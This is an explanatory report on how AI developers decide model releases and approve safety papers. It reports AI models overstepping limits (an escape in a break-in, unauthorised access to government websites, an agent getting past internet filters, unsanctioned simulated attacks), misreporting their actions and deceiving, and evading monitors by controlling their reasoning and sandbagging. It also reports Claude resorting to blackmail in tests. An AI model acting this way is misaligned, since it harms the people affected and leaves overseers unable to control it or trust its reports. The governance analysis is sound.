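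In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano says he sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term", and doubts that the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable. He adds that joining the board is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

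His technical knowledge may matter more than his vote, because someone who has done this research is more likely to notice when a briefing from management leaves out an important test. But the framework doesn't give the committee its own evaluators, and a few directors can't repeat months of testing.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic followed in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate and whether to deploy it, after staff reported on its capabilities and safeguards. The officer's other duties included making sure the policy had enough resources, receiving reports that the company had broken it, and telling the board about serious breaches. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and Anthropic's chief science officer, took the post in October 2024.

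Requiring two signatures helps only if the second person is willing to refuse. Kaplan is better placed to refuse than an ordinary employee, since he is one of the founders who together control most of the shareholder vote. But as a founder, he also has a very large financial stake in the company's success. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the officer to be independent of management or to own no shares.

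If the two officers chose to go ahead, the 2025 policy required them first to send their decision, the underlying report and any feedback on the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They did not need either body's consent. This requirement was still better than OpenAI's general promise of "visibility", because it specified which documents went to the board and when.

Anthropic's trust has no vote on individual models. When the company introduced it in 2023, the trustees were to serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Trustees who thought a release was reckless would have to persuade the board or change some of its members, which would be impractical in the week before a launch. The trustees have a larger role when the rules change. Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed amendments, and the board approved them after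 consulting the trust.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and made Risk Reports central to it. The company writes these reports itself and said it would publish them, with some redactions, every three to six months. The policy requires outside experts to review a report only in certain circumstances. These reviewers see a version with few or no redactions and publish their assessment.

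The public learns more from a Risk Report than from a table of test scores, because the company has to commit to a conclusion. But Anthropic makes the argument and usually also decides whether it is convincing. A reader can criticise the argument without knowing what Anthropic left out.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework named three councils that might approve the company's response when a model approached a dangerous level of capability: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework joined the names with "and/or", so it did not specify which councils had to agree. For misuse risks, it allowed the general release of a model above such a level only after an appropriate governance body had found the safety case adequate.

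In April 2025 Google DeepMind described its AGI Safety Council as a group led by Shane Legg, a co-founder, that analyses risks and recommends safety measures. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, who led work on responsibility, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews research and projects against Google's AI principles. The framework doesn't explain what happens if the councils disagree, or whether the head of Google DeepMind or of Google can overrule them. This gap is significant because several of the company's product divisions may be waiting for the same model.

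At Microsoft, the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Under the company's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 (a title OpenAI later used for its own document), they receive the test results and a recommendation. The recommendation must include arguments that safeguards have brought the risk down to medium or low, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy the model securely. Microsoft explicitly weighs benefits at this stage, while OpenAI's framework limits the SAG to assessing risk and leaves any consideration of benefits to the chief executive.

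Microsoft and OpenAI also have a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which they set up to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In principle, this was an unusually strong check because it brought people from another company into the decision. Microsoft had its own reputation to protect, although it also wanted to sell the models. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor its Frontier Governance Framework mentions the DSB, and it is hard to tell from public documents whether the board still has to approve any releases.

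Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, sets clear limits on development and release but gives little detail about who applies them. Meta said it would stop developing a model that posed a critical risk and would not release one that posed a high risk until it had reduced the risk to a moderate level. Research and product teams, joined by reviewers from other disciplines when needed, assess the remaining risk. A "leadership team" then approves the release, asks for more information or requires more safeguards. Meta doesn't identify the members of that team or provide for an appeal. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so probably no one at Meta could reverse a release he wanted.

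### A model with weak safeguards

Suppose evaluators find that a new model can help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. That would put it above OpenAI's High threshold. The company has added filters, but testers keep getting past them, and the evaluators believe the model isn't ready for release.

At OpenAI, the evaluators can put this in the Safeguards Report, which covers the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence, but they have no vote. Even if the SAG agrees with them and recommends a delay, the chief executive can reject the recommendation. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so the chief executive would have to maintain that they do. The framework makes the SAG responsible for assessing that question but gives the chief executive the final decision.

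The SSC could stop the launch if it heard about the dispute in time. The framework doesn't expressly require the chief executive to tell the committee about overruling the SAG. Kolter might learn of it from the papers he receives as an observer, or an employee might ask for the summary of the recommendation and report a concern. If the committee found out only after the launch, it would have to order the company to withdraw a model from paying customers, which is much harder than stopping a launch.

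Under Anthropic's 2025 procedure, Dario Amodei and Kaplan would both have to find the safeguards adequate before the model could be released. If they did, the board and the trust would receive the report and the feedback before the launch, including any evaluators' objections recorded in the feedback. The directors could intervene because they have authority over the chief executive, while the trustees could only press the directors to act. Under the 2026 policy, the company would also have to defend its risk assessment in a public report, perhaps months later.

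Anthropic's procedure makes it harder for one person to force a release and makes the board more likely to learn of the disagreement beforehand. OpenAI's procedure is stronger for stopping a release in an emergency, because a named committee has explicit authority to do so and two attorneys general have an interest in whether the committee can use that authority. Combining the two procedures would probably be better than using either alone.

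The table sets out each company's arrangements as its own documents describe them. The last column covers voluntary commitments and excludes legal requirements.

| Developer | Who tests | Who advises | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | What it has committed to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 framework and restructuring conditions) | Internal evaluators, with outside testers in some cases | SAG | Chief executive or a designee | SSC, or the full board | Scope and results of tests and reasons for release; safeguards for models above High |
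| Anthropic (2025 procedure; 2026 reporting rules) | Internal evaluators, with some outside testing | Internal teams and outside experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | Board; the trust only through the directors it elects | Risk Reports every three to six months, with redactions |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Internal evaluators, with outside experts as needed | Safety staff and the AGI Safety Council | An "appropriate" governance body, which may be one of three councils | Not stated | No fixed list; aims to tell governments about certain serious unmitigated risks |
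| Microsoft (February 2025) | Internal evaluators, with outside experts as needed | Staff who prepare the deployment recommendation | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Not stated; the DSB's current role is unclear | Capabilities, limits, evaluations and risk level, with sensitive details removed |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with outside experts in some cases | Reviewers from several disciplines, as needed | An unnamed "leadership team" | Not stated | No fixed list |

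## How often has a safety review stopped or changed a release?

Nobody outside the companies can say how often a safety review stops or changes a release, because developers seldom announce the result of an individual review. Reporters, court witnesses and the companies have disclosed about a dozen cases, most of them involving OpenAI. In the early cases, from 2022 and 2023, a company went ahead with a launch despite an objection or an executive allegedly tried to skip a review. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI halted training runs, restricted one model and cancelled the release of another.

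### India, Bing and GPT-4 Turbo

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) in 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. It listed GPT-4 among the models that had been through this review.

Microsoft had reportedly let the public use GPT-4 before that review took place. In 2022 it tested the model on Bing users in India without telling them what they were using. OpenAI advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which relays an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in *The New Yorker*. Semafor noted in 2023 that Microsoft did not at first disclose the test or anything it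 had learned from it.

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety employee, testified about the India test in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model posed no huge risk but that the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that building artificial general intelligence probably required a lot of money. She also agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI handled safety better than Musk's own company, xAI. Neither answer explains why the review didn't happen. OpenAI's better defence is that Microsoft ran the test, apparently against OpenAI's advice.

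Before the public launch of the Bing chatbot in February 2023, OpenAI warned Microsoft that releasing a chatbot based on GPT-4 too early was risky and that reducing the inaccurate and strange answers might take time. Microsoft launched anyway, according to The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which relays *The Wall Street Journal*. The chatbot soon told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape, and Microsoft restricted its responses. Users in India appear to have used the same chatbot months earlier, according to Fortune (2023), so Microsoft may also have had some warning from its own test.

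In the third early case, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in a video deposition that Sam Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go to the DSB. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said "No", according to *Openai musk v altman mira murati* (2026), a copy of a report by The Verge. She had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, who reportedly did not confirm the exemption. *The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Futurism's *Under Oath* also describes the exchange, but it draws on the same deposition, so it isn't independent confirmation.

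Murati's testimony is good evidence of what Altman told her, since she gave it under oath and took part in the conversation. It doesn't show that GPT-4 Turbo launched without a review. It also doesn't rule out a misunderstanding between Altman and the lawyers, although Murati complained more broadly that he told one person one thing and another person the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). She called her criticism "completely management related", which suggests she saw this as bad leadership more than as a campaign against safety.

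Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman, who testified the following week, argued that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI and control it. It also reports that Musk's lawyers used testimony from Murati and others to attack Altman's credibility. Musk's motives are irrelevant to what OpenAI's lawyers said about GPT-4 Turbo. Whatever Altman meant, the episode exposed a weakness in the procedure, because a chief executive could tell a colleague that a model was exempt, and the colleague had to think of calling the general counsel to find out otherwise.

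### The pauses of summer 2026

The July break-in at Hugging Face was one of two reasons OpenAI had to stop work that summer. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened the isolation and monitoring of the training systems.

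The other reason came from OpenAI's own tests of Astra, a model that had no part in the break-in. On the night of 6 August, after several days of evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that this followed the Preparedness Framework's rules for Critical models. OpenAI deserves some credit for acting more than three weeks before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

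OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, for both reasons. The Free Press Journal reported that the company insisted its new safety measures were not solely a response to Hugging Face. That claim is plausible, but it makes the effect of the Astra tests hard to isolate. Engineers were already rebuilding the training systems when the evaluators reported their results.

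The August rules also let some fairly junior staff stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, and they don't have to persuade the chief executive first. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, quoted by Constantin.

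In September OpenAI again paused the training of its most advanced models. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). One agent had got past filters meant to keep it off the internet and used a public chatbot (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*).

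### Astra, released with limits

By 1 September the evaluators had much stronger evidence of Astra's ability to attack software. It had scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers during training, the evaluators built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate test run by experts, it broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of the underlying computer.

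A safety evaluation clearly changed the product that customers received when OpenAI released the model on 3 September. The standard version refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing a working demonstration of an attack, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers got the full cybersecurity features at first, with wider access for people who defend computer systems to follow.

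The case for releasing Astra at all rested on other tests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted tempting targets around some very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. Without its production safeguards, Sol pursued the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

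However, OpenAI acknowledged on launch day, in its *Safety overview* (2026), that Astra's monitorability had fallen. The model was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told it to underperform on purpose (sandbagging), the monitors didn't catch it. OpenAI responded by monitoring all of Astra's tool use by customers, but the monitors rely partly on the reasoning that Astra had learned to control. The company said these results came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall.

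That is a reasonable answer, but OpenAI's rules didn't require a very demanding one. Its 2025 framework lists sandbagging and undermining safeguards as "research categories", which OpenAI studies but has not yet given thresholds like those for hacking or biological weapons. If evaluators find that a model can hide what it is doing, they therefore have to persuade the company to act, whereas a finding that it can hack well enough triggers a written requirement.

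On 28 September, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, and had done so more often than earlier OpenAI models (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). The result is hard to interpret because Astra often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation. Astra had already been on sale for more than three weeks when the institute published the result.

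### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. OpenAI researchers had raised concerns about the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned task without checking back.

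Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and described a trade-off between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task gets difficult (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). GPT-6.1 had improved on laziness, so product managers would have had a case for releasing it, because customers want an agent that doesn't give up. But OpenAI had argued four weeks earlier that a model with Astra's hacking ability could do serious harm even without a malicious user. A successor that was more persistent and less honest about its actions increased that danger.

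News outlets described the release as delayed, shelved or cancelled. "Cancelled" is accurate for the release but too strong for the base model, which OpenAI plans to keep and use to train later versions of GPT-6. The decision still put OpenAI at a commercial disadvantage. The announcement came the day before its annual developer conference and the same day Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, and some users promised to switch.

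Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as an attempt to make the product sound powerful. He rejected that explanation, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. He gave OpenAI "a fair bit of credit", but objected that the company appeared to have made the decision alone and that competitors who were further behind might decide differently.

### Anthropic and Meta

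Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a restricted release in spring 2026 instead of offering it to all its customers. Embarrassment over Claude's unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing can't have prompted the restriction, because Anthropic didn't disclose that access until July.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He was suggesting at the time that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. The delay may well have happened for the reason he gave, but his remark is weaker evidence than the test results OpenAI published for Astra.

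### Reviews, incidents and committees

The table sorts these cases by outcome and by what seems to have prompted each one. It leaves out GPT-4 Turbo because the dispute is over whether it needed a review. It includes an unnamed OpenAI model that played a key part in the Hugging Face attack and that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026).

| Outcome | After internal tests, advice or review | After an incident |
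|---|---|---|
| Cancelled | GPT-6.1 Astra (base model kept) | Unnamed OpenAI model, deactivated |
| Delayed | Parts of Astra's development; Meta's Muse model, on Zuckerberg's account | OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning; its September training pause |
| Delayed for both reasons | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The same run |
| Released with limits | Astra; Claude Mythos Preview | Bing chatbot, restricted only after launch |
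| Released or tested unchanged | o1-preview; GPT-4 in India, against OpenAI's reported advice | None known |

The left-hand column probably makes internal review look more effective than it is. OpenAI made its decisions about Astra and GPT-6.1 after the Hugging Face break-in, when another escape would have been a disaster for the company. In July it launched GPT-5.6 although it knew the model showed concerning misaligned behaviour, and in September it held back GPT-6.1 over broadly similar behaviour. GPT-6.1 may have been worse, but the break-in may also have led OpenAI to apply a stricter standard. If so, the same test results would not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

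There is no public evidence that a committee overruled a chief executive in any of these cases. OpenAI's announcements about Astra in August and September present the decisions as the company's own and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the Safety and Security Committee. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported that the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the test results for o1-preview before its launch in 2024. OpenAI released the model without any publicly known change at the committee's request.

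The board came closest to an overruling when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, though the dismissal was not about a pending release. According to TechCrunch, the India test was one of the warning signs that led to it. Tasha McCauley, a director at the time, testified that the board did not trust the information it was getting. Altman had not told the directors about the decision to launch ChatGPT, so they had no chance to object. They reversed the dismissal within days, after employees sided with Altman and Microsoft worked to bring him back.

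The committees may still have influence, since an overruling happens only when persuasion has failed. A chief executive who expects the Safety and Security Committee to halt a launch has good reason to postpone it first and call the delay his own decision. Altman may also have agreed with his evaluators about GPT-6.1.

### Why outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate

An outsider's estimate could be far off, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company's teams prepare 20 models or major updates in a year. Managers drop four before review because they expect the safety staff to object. The reviewers object to four of the remaining 16, and the chief executive accepts two of the objections and overrules two. Only one of the two resulting holds becomes public, so an outsider could miss the other hold and the four dropped releases.

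The reviewers objected to 25% of the releases they saw, and the chief executive overruled half of those objections. If the dropped projects count too, safety concerns stopped 30% of what the teams had prepared. An outsider sees 14 launches, one hold and no overrides, and concludes that safety reviews stop about 7% of releases. With different numbers, the public figure could be too high instead, for example if a company announces every hold and reviewers let almost everything else through.

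Projects that managers drop early are the hardest to count, even for someone inside the company. A product manager who hears informally from an evaluator that a feature will fail may never submit it, so no committee will have a record of refusing it. OpenAI now puts models like Astra through an alignment evaluation that can block them from internal use. A model that fails might go back for more training without anyone outside the company knowing it existed. A review can also lead a company to add a filter or remove a feature without delaying the launch, which then looks routine.

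Companies also have more reason to disclose holds than overrides. A company can gain some goodwill by announcing that it has held a model back, and OpenAI published its August pauses within weeks, although *The Wall Street Journal* broke the news about GPT-6.1. Nobody gains by announcing that an executive ignored a safety reviewer. The details of the India test and the argument over GPT-4 Turbo came out only through a magazine investigation and a lawsuit, and there was no sworn testimony about them until 2026.

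That lag undermines the apparent contrast between careless launches in 2022 and 2023 and careful ones in 2026. If an executive overrode a safety objection this year, the public might not learn of it until about 2029. Someone at OpenAI could probably use the Safety Advisory Group's records to count the formal objections and overrides now.

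## How does a safety paper get approved for publication?

A safety paper normally needs approval from the author's manager and a research leader, and often from lawyers, security staff, policy staff and press officers. This internal approval is known as publication review. The paper tends to stay inside the company until everyone has agreed to publish it, whereas in a launch review, a product goes ahead unless someone has a good enough reason to stop it.

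### From draft to approval

Companies publish little about the procedure, and the order of the steps varies. The author's manager usually sees the draft first and asks whether the result is sound and worth several weeks of the author's time to write up. A research lead then checks the draft against other teams' work. For example, a paper on how to stop a model cheating at its tests might describe a training method the company hasn't disclosed.

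Lawyers check the paper for trade secrets, personal data, copyright problems and sentences that an opponent could quote in court. Security staff ask whether an attacker could use it. Policy staff read it as a regulator might. Communications staff read it as a journalist might, and often ask whether the most damaging sentence is necessary.

OpenAI's ban on filibusters applies to launches, and no developer is known to have a similar rule for papers. If a lawyer is too busy to reply before a conference deadline, the paper misses that deadline just as it would if the lawyer had refused.

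Each added reviewer makes approval less likely, even if every reviewer is lenient. If five reviewers each approve nine papers in ten and their objections are unrelated, about 59% of papers get past all five. The real figure is probably higher, since reviewers often object to the same papers and mostly ask for changes. But authors also learn what the most cautious reviewer will accept and choose their next project accordingly.

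### Google's "sensitive topics" review

Google's process is the best documented, because employees described internal correspondence to Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin in December 2020. Google already reviewed papers for problems such as the disclosure of trade secrets. That year it added another round of review for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June. Researchers had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing such a topic, so a press officer's doubts could end a project before anyone had written a draft.

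The list covered dozens of topics. Some were politically delicate, such as China, religion and COVID-19, and others were technologies Google sold or used, such as content recommendation systems. The most worrying entry was any study of bias in Google's own services, because outsiders rarely have the data to study this themselves.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager told researchers who had written a paper on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The researchers then removed every reference to Google products, including YouTube. Their draft had expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published paper says they can promote accurate information and fairness.

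Reviewers also had a reference to Google Translate's mistakes softened in another paper. A third paper showed that language models could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 emails with reviewers, its authors removed a discussion of the legal risks, and Google published the finding. That edit is easier to defend, since the authors were not lawyers and readers still got the result.

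These cases suggest that the review changed papers more often than it stopped them. Jeff Dean, then a senior vice president, said Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the previous year. But Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, said there would be "a serious problem of censorship" if Google blocked papers for reasons unrelated to good peer review. An edited paper can also mislead readers more than an unpublished one, because they assume it includes all the authors' concerns.

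Mitchell's co-lead, Timnit Gebru, left Google that December after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she co-wrote about the harms of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her after she questioned an order not to publish it. Google says it accepted her resignation and made it effective earlier. Dean said the paper dwelled on potential harms without discussing the work under way to address them.

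A conference referee might also have made Dean's criticism, and would then have asked the authors to add the missing work. Google's managers could block the paper before it reached a referee, and their company was building the technology the paper criticised. Dave and Dastin could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review, so the dispute is poor evidence about that rule. The paper still came out in March 2021.

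### DeepMind's embargo

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former research scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes new rules that included a six-month embargo on some papers and a requirement for several approvals. The embargo applied to "strategic" papers on generative AI. One researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer", as quoted in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

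The scientists said DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. ITdaily reports that the company withheld the work on OpenAI's models to avoid seeming hostile. Protecting Google's secrets would not easily explain that restriction. If developers spare each other in this way, the public loses findings from some of the people best able to spot a dangerous flaw.

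According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. That addresses the complaint about how much DeepMind publishes, but not the scientists' more serious complaint about which papers it held back.

The rules do not appear to have loosened since. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told Albergotti (2026) that commercial pressure meant some research couldn't be shared as openly. He said this was "a shame on the one hand, but it's understandable". Nolan's August article mentions no change to the embargo. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the laboratory that month, could presumably revise it.

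Google may have lost some staff because of the restrictions. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks researchers' careers, found that in spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one who left, but in summer 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' pay, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep much of their own research private, so freedom to publish is unlikely to be their main attraction.

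It is harder to tell whether DeepMind treats safety papers more generously than capabilities papers. In the same month as the Financial Times report, DeepMind published a paper of more than 100 pages on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence. But former researchers had said it was especially cautious about papers that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals, according to *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay based partly on conversations with staff at the developers. A general safety plan may therefore get approved more easily than a comparison that would help a customer choose a safer model.

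### OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

Current and former OpenAI staff have given conflicting accounts of how freely they can publish. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in 2025 that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe), but warned that he was unusually willing to ignore pressure. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he had met resistance on several projects that drew attention to such risks.

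Some of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of work each person had in mind. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the essay's author that the Superalignment team had mostly been free to publish. A former policy researcher described a growing number of obstacles, and said it was "much harder" to publish work that raised a problem without offering a solution. Policy papers often include recommendations for how a government should deal with the company, which technical papers on training seldom do.

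Some safety research also lacked a suitable outlet. *Announcing*, a post introducing OpenAI's new blog for alignment research, says that an alignment researcher who had joined the company found more safety research there than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. *Hello World*, the new blog's opening post, invites ideas that are "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". The blog should help with work that researchers never got round to writing up, but it won't help much with a paper that a reviewer dislikes unless posts there face a lighter review.

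Two Anthropic researchers described a presumption in favour of publishing safety work. One told the essay's author in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even if this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. The other said in 2025 that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Neither described a similar presumption for capability research. Both were anonymous and still worked there, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a written policy, though they agree.

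Meta's review is harder to describe from outside, and the main public dispute there concerns lawyers' intervention in research on the company's products.

### Reasons to withhold a paper

A reviewer who objects to a paper can delay it, cut parts of it, share it privately with other developers or keep it secret. *On closed-door AI safety research* concludes that ordinary causes, such as lack of time, probably account for most unpublished safety work. When someone deliberately holds a paper back, the right remedy depends on the reason.

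The strongest reason to delay or withhold a safety paper is that it would help someone misuse a model. If researchers find a way past the safeguards of a model already on sale, the company can warn other developers, fix the flaw and publish later without the exact prompts. Full secrecy makes sense for a usable recipe for a weapon, but even then the company can usually disclose that its safeguards failed and how often.

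Some safety research also makes models more capable. Training on human feedback, for example, began as an alignment technique and then made commercial chatbots possible. Redacting this kind of research often fails because the useful part is also the dangerous part. Delaying publication only postpones the problem, and sharing the method with rivals gives it to the people most likely to use it. Withholding the method can be right, but the argument for doing so is much weaker if the company then uses it to build a stronger model.

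Companies can normally protect a trade secret by cutting a few details from a paper. In 2026, Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote a proposal that companies should avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. He says he had the company's permission to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, and gave him a version without company secrets, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Redaction works less well when the secret itself creates the risk. A model's architecture, meaning its internal design, can determine whether anyone can monitor it. Anthropic lets staff share a great deal with METR's evaluators but excludes architectures because it considers them especially likely to leak.

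A contract with a customer or data supplier may forbid the company from revealing certain information, but removing names or asking permission is often enough to allow publication. The company can waive restrictions in its employees' contracts, because it wrote them. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reported in November 2026 that some DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that bar them from criticising Google for life. Google told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave.

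Legal risk can justify correcting a careless claim about the law or briefly delaying a paper while lawyers check the facts. It is a poor reason to permanently withhold a finding about a danger to customers, who remain in danger whether or not the company publishes. Sharing the paper privately may not reduce that risk, since other companies would then have copies in their files.

Potential embarrassment justifies delaying a paper by a few days at most, so that the company can prepare its response. Publishing such findings does put a company at a disadvantage, though. Anthropic attracted a lot of hostile coverage in 2025 after it published tests in which Claude resorted to blackmail, while rivals that published nothing similar were spared. Requiring all companies to disclose would spread that burden more fairly than letting each one keep quiet.

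A company may also object that a paper describes a problem without offering a fix. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that an OpenAI executive urged staff to "build solutions" after a dispute over economic research. A short delay can give colleagues time to check an alarming early result or work on a remedy. A company that delays indefinitely assumes that it is more likely than anyone else to find the remedy, which is doubtful for the hardest problems in alignment. Google's security researchers at Project Zero normally give other companies 90 days to fix a software flaw before publishing the details. Developers could set a similar limit for their own safety findings.

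### Sharing with rivals but not the public

Developers have an official channel for private sharing through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in 2023. In March 2025, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed an agreement drawn up by the forum to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that, based on the forum's public information, it was unclear how binding the agreement was, and the agreement did not seem to cover techniques for making models safer. A developer might therefore learn that a rival's model had a dangerous ability without learning how the rival controlled it.

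Competition gives companies a reason to keep those techniques secret. In an April 2025 study of self-driving cars, Sandhaus and colleagues found that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. An AI developer that can stop its model from cheating on programming tasks has a safer and better product, so it may want to keep the method secret for the same reason.

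One former OpenAI employee said that breakthroughs also tend to spread by word of mouth, which mostly helps companies whose staff live near each other. This may have become less common since October 2026, when OpenAI fired Balesni and two other safety researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising concerns. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. One of them, Tomek Korbak, told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules on what staff may tell auditors.

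Even a well-run private channel leaves out customers, academics and most governments. It suits a flaw that attackers could exploit immediately, but is much less suitable for an embarrassing finding, because the companies that receive it may have the same problem and also want to keep it quiet.

### When a good reason covers a bad one

Almost any safety paper could help an attacker or a competitor a little, so a reviewer who dislikes a paper can usually find a respectable objection. Suppose a team discovers a safety technique that works but makes a model much more expensive to run. If the company publishes it, people will ask why the company doesn't use it. A manager can avoid that question by objecting, perhaps correctly, that the technique might also help rivals improve their models.

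How much a reviewer cuts can show whether the reason is security. If a paper could help attackers, the reviewer should be able to identify the dangerous passage and approve the rest. Removing YouTube's name from a paper on recommendation systems protected no secret, since it is well known that YouTube recommends videos. DeepMind's six-month embargo fits its commercial purpose, because a method loses value as competitors catch up, but a bar on papers about OpenAI's weaknesses does not fit that purpose.

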